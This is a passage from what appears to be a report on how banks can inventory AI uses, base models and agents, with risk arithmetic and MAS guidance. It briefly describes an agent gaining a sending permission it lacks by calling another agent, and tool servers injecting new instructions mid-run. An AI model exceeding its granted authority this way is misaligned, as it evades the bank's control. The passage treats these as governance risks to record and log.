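| Which uses depend on this base model? | None found, because the row names only the vendor | Loan recommendations, complaints, fraud alerts |
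| What needs retesting after the lending policy changes? | Nothing flagged; last validation March, "fit for use" | Loan recommendations and complaints |
| What needs retesting after the loan vendor moves to version 2 of the base model? | Nothing flagged | Loan recommendations, once the vendor tells the bank |

Once the loan assistant moves to version 2, only the chatbot and the fraud tool still run on version 1. If the developer then withdraws version 1, the bank has to replace the model in those two products. The bank should also keep the loan assistant's old link to version 1, with its dates, as a record of past decisions.

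A query like this finds a use only if every link is recorded correctly. Three links connect the loan use to the base model: use to product, product to fine-tuned model, and fine-tuned model to base model. If staff record each link correctly 90% of the time, and errors are independent, the query has about a 73% chance (0.9³) of finding a given use. A bank with 20 such uses would miss about five, and the search results would not show that any were missing.

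Security teams already search ordinary software in this way. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) notes that existing platforms such as Dependency-Track can read CycloneDX files. There is less evidence that this works for AI products with several suppliers. Narayanan and Nagaraj tested their linked inventory only in a simulation, and no bank has published results from using one in practice.

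### Agents that appear and disappear

An employee can now set up an AI agent in minutes and delete it a week later. Suppose 500 employees each create one agent a month and use it for 14 days. They will create 6,000 agents in a year, but only about 230 will exist on any given day, so an annual inventory would record less than 4% of them. More frequent returns would help a little, but it makes more sense for the software that runs the agents to record each one before it starts. People would then have to approve only new types of agent, or agents with unusual permissions. This would still miss any agent an employee built outside the bank's own platform.

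Agents can also call other agents. Suppose one agent drafts refusal letters and isn't permitted to send them but can call a second agent that is. The first agent can then get letters sent, even though its own record doesn't list that permission. The bank has to follow the links here too, and treat an agent as having its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach. It should record which calls it allows and log the calls agents actually make.

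*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) argues that existing bills of materials barely cover what an agent is allowed to do, and proposes a separate record of the authority people have delegated to it. The 2026 paper on agent skills proposes a CycloneDX document that lists each skill an agent can load, with its permissions and dependencies. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) would add system prompts, stored memory and the servers that supply an agent's tools. Such a server can insert new instructions while the agent is running, so a list made beforehand might not describe what the agent did. All three are research proposals, and the survey describes its version as a concept without working software.

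Singapore has gone furthest in preparing guidance for the financial sector. In March 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2026) announced a handbook on managing AI risk, written with a consortium of 24 banks, insurers and other firms through the MindForge project. One of its four sections covers finding AI, rating its importance and keeping an inventory. The handbook is already available, with case studies from financial firms, and covers generative AI and agents as well as older techniques. But the authority has set up another working group to develop resources for newer technologies such as agents, so the guidance on those is less mature.

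The authority's "Know Your Agent" protocol is still only a plan. *MAS to develop Know Your Agent protocol for finance* (Tan, 2026) reports that the authority's managing director announced the plan on 19 November 2026. The protocol would help a bank establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate before deciding which transactions to allow. It is for agents that act for customers, for example by making a payment. A bank's inventory wouldn't list these agents because the bank doesn't own them, so the protocol would complement an inventory of the bank's own agents. A bank that has verified an agent's mandate may still not know which base model the agent runs on.

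### Cost, secrecy and parts nobody can see

Linked records take work to keep, but for uses that a bank tests properly, that work is small compared with the testing. If a bank has 20 important uses with ten parts each, and each part takes half an hour to establish and enter, setting up the records takes 100 hours. If each part changes twice a year and an update takes ten minutes, maintenance adds about 67 hours a year. Grading the test answers for the same 20 uses, at two updates a year each, takes about 3,100 hours. The records could also save some testing by showing which uses a change doesn't affect. The bank wouldn't do such testing for a tool that only corrects grammar, and keeping ten linked records for it would be a waste of time.

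Stale entries are a more serious problem. IRS policy required staff to update entries at least once a year and whenever something important changed, but the inventory still had the faults that GAO found. Linked records have more fields that can go out of date, and a precise-looking answer from old data could mislead people more than an obviously incomplete list. The bank can reduce this risk for the parts it controls by having software write the record. For example, when the lending team publishes new instructions, the system that stores them can enter the version and date. For the vendor's parts, the bank needs a notice or an updated bill, and it should show the date of the last confirmation beside every answer.

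Vendors may refuse to list their components because competitors or attackers could learn from the list. Both concerns are legitimate, but to find shared dependencies, a bank needs only the base model's name and version, the host, and an identifier that changes whenever the vendor changes its own parts. It doesn't need the training data or the wording of the vendor's prompt. GAO suggested a similar compromise to the IRS, whose criminal investigators worried about revealing their methods. The IRS could put a general entry in the main inventory and keep the sensitive details in a separate one. The bank would have to protect its own records too, since a complete map of its suppliers would be useful to an attacker.

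Even a cooperative vendor won't be able to see some parts. The bank should follow the G7 list and record these as "unknown", because staff can search for that word but not for a missing row. When a developer announces a serious flaw in its model, the bank can treat every use with an unknown base model as possibly affected until the vendor rules it out. A provenance test may help with a few of these uses. But if half the answers are "unknown", the search will return so many uses that the bank would do better to spend its effort on contracts.

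### Keeping the inventory and adding a few fields

A bank with hundreds of scorecards and a dozen AI products may not need a graph. It could leave the scorecards' entries as they are and add five columns for the AI products: the base model and version, the host and any gateway, how and when the bank learned this, the date of the last known change, and a replacement the bank has tested. Anyone could then filter a spreadsheet by base model and find all three of the bank's products that use it.

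This depends on everyone using the same name for the same model, so staff should choose the name from a fixed list. When a product uses several models, several products share one lending policy, or agents call one another, staff would have to copy the same fact into many rows and correct every copy after a change.

| Task | Ordinary inventory | Inventory with extra fields | Use-case register | AI bill of materials | Linked records |
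|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding where a model is used | Partly; by product name | Yes, for listed products | Finds uses, but may name only the vendor | No; it describes the product, not the bank's uses | Yes, where staff have recorded the links |
| Naming who answers for it | One owner | One owner, plus the suppliers | A contact for each use | The producer of each part | An owner for each use and part |
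| Prompting a review when it changes | Only if someone reports the change | The same, with a date to check against | Often only once a year | Yes, if the vendor sends a new bill | Lists what to retest once someone enters the change |
| Showing shared dependencies | Rarely | Yes, for simple products | Rarely | Yes, if the bank combines its bills | Yes, including indirect ones |

The extra fields provide most of the benefit for simple products and take very little work, so it makes sense to start with them. Linked records are worth the additional work for high-risk uses with many parts and for agents that call one another. Bills of materials are most useful as a way for vendors to supply the data for either approach. Of these records, a use-case register best serves examiners and members of the public who want to know what an organisation does with AI, which is why governments set theirs up.

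A bank could check its choice with an unannounced drill. Someone picks a base model and asks for every use that depends on it, while a second team asks the vendors directly. The bank can then see how long the search took and compare the two answers to count the uses it missed.
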